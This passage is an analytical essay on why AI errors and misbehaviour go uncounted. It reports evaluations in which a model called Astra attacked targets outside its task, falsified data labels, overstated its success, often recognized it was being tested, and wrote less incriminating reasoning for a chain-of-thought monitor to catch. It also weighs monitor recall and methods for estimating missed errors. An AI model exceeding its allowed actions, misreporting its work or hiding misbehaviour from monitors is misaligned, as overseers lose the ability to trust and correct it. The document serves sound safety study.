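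But a model that shows no bad behaviour on one test may still behave badly on another. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra other difficult hacking tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 samples. Explicitly forbidding access reduced this to 2 of 500 samples. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the Institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its actions.

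In Apollo's data-labelling test, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run the test only 100 times on Astra, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. The instructions mattered here too, since Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 further runs in which the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do.

Apollo doesn't treat Astra's low rate as substantial evidence that the model is well behaved. Apollo had only three days for the whole evaluation, and Astra's written reasoning often showed awareness of being tested, including in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. A model that behaves well because it recognizes a test may behave differently in deployment.

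The researchers in all these tests could identify false reports because they knew the truth or could inspect what the model had done. They measured how often models misbehave, not how often a person reading the final report would believe a false one. If 29% of claims are false, a reader who believes every report would miss all of the false claims, while a reader who runs the program could catch them all.

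### Proofs and papers by machines

Expert reviewers usually have no answer key. Even though a mathematical proof is either valid or invalid, a competent reader can overlook an invalid step. Bowkis and colleagues classify proving a mathematical result as a crisp task, the opposite of a fuzzy one, yet they also cite false but compelling mathematical proofs from work by Feldman and Karbasi (2025).

Mathematics is a useful test of expert review because a proof that seems right to its readers and later turns out to be wrong clearly contains an error they missed. In most other research, a failed conclusion could also result from bad luck or a reasonable judgement that didn't work out.

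When OpenAI launched Astra, it released two results on the gaps between prime numbers. One is a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, an improvement on the previous bound of 240. OpenAI published the proofs with abridged reasoning and materials for verifying them, so mathematicians can check the result instead of relying on Astra, though checking it still takes work.

In October 2026 OpenAI published a collection of mathematics manuscripts written by an AI model, some of them formally checked and some not. In a formal check, someone writes the proof in a language that a computer program can verify step by step. Good writing can't get a false step past the program, as it might with a tired referee. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the manuscript, because if the two differ, the program may have verified a proof of something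 else.

The manuscripts without a formal check depend on ordinary review, and they are too recent for the lack of known corrections to mean much. They could eventually provide good evidence about missed errors if experts judged the proofs first and others then tried to formalize them. Each accepted proof that formalization showed to be wrong would count as a missed error. A failed attempt to formalize a proof would not show that it was wrong, because some correct proofs are hard to formalize.

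Research papers can rarely be tested so cleanly, but a reviewer who has already studied the question has a considerable advantage. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) describes papers that AI agents wrote on questions human researchers had already worked on. Those researchers rejected the agents' papers.

It is encouraging that the agents' work didn't persuade well-informed experts. But the original researchers knew far more about the questions than a typical reviewer would, so their rejections can't show whether the work would have persuaded an outsider. Rejections also don't measure the number of errors, because a reviewer can reject a paper that contains no false statements but doesn't answer the question.

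### Errors that nobody counted

Lists of known AI errors leave out the ones that everybody missed. Bowkis and colleagues remark that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. That may be true, but known errors would look fairly easy to catch in any case, since somebody caught them. Unlike reports from users and reviewers, tests on impossible tasks avoid this problem for false claims of completion.

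OpenAI measures factual errors partly on conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a mistake. In these conversations, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but only 3% fewer of its responses contained an error, because it made more claims per response. OpenAI chose these conversations because they are especially prone to errors, so error rates in ordinary use should be lower. But the set leaves out conversations in which the user believed everything, so a model could improve on this test without making fewer of the mistakes that users miss.

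The same problem arises when the checking is automated. To predict how Astra would behave inside the company, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks and had both Astra and Sol produce the next turn of each. An automated monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4 for severity. It flagged 34 of Astra's turns at severity 3 or above, compared with 73 of Sol's. Milder flags, which often involve overstating confidence or success, fell from 19.5% of tasks with Sol to 13.6% with Astra.

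Part of this improvement could be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. The monitor judges misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found in separate tests that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. Flags could therefore have fallen because Astra misbehaved less, because it wrote less about misbehaving, or both. The other tests make a real improvement likely, but its size can't be determined from the number of flags alone.

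OpenAI had tried to estimate what an earlier version of the monitor would miss. That version identified 97.6% of serious cases in repeated checks of 21 real transcripts, and it gave 63 borderline cases a serious rating 69% of the time. But somebody had already found and labelled all of these transcripts, so the figures don't cover misbehaviour that nobody had recognized.

In a harder test, OpenAI removed the description of each known type of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions and then showed it examples of that type. The monitor still gave 95% of the serious cases a rating of at least 2, but it rated fewer than half of them at 3. People mainly reviewed cases rated 3 or 4, so the monitor might have noticed more than half of the serious misbehaviour of an unfamiliar kind without a person reviewing it. OpenAI was developing further checks to send unusual cases with lower ratings to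 reviewers.

Comparing two reviewers' findings is another way to estimate missed errors. Suppose one reviewer finds 30 errors in a set of manuscripts and another finds 20, with 15 on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors. If the two work independently and all errors are equally easy to find, the second reviewer's 20 errors are about half of the total, so there are about 40 errors. Together the reviewers found 35, so about five remain.

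The estimate fails if some errors are convincing enough to fool both reviewers. If there were 60 more errors that neither reviewer could recognize, their lists would be the same, and the calculation would still suggest that five errors remain when the true number is 65. Adding more reviewers with the same training wouldn't necessarily help, since they might all miss the same 60.

Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by using questions with known answers. Researchers could plant errors in real manuscripts, but the result would apply only to errors like the planted ones. They would leave out any mistakes that optimization produces if they couldn't think of them.
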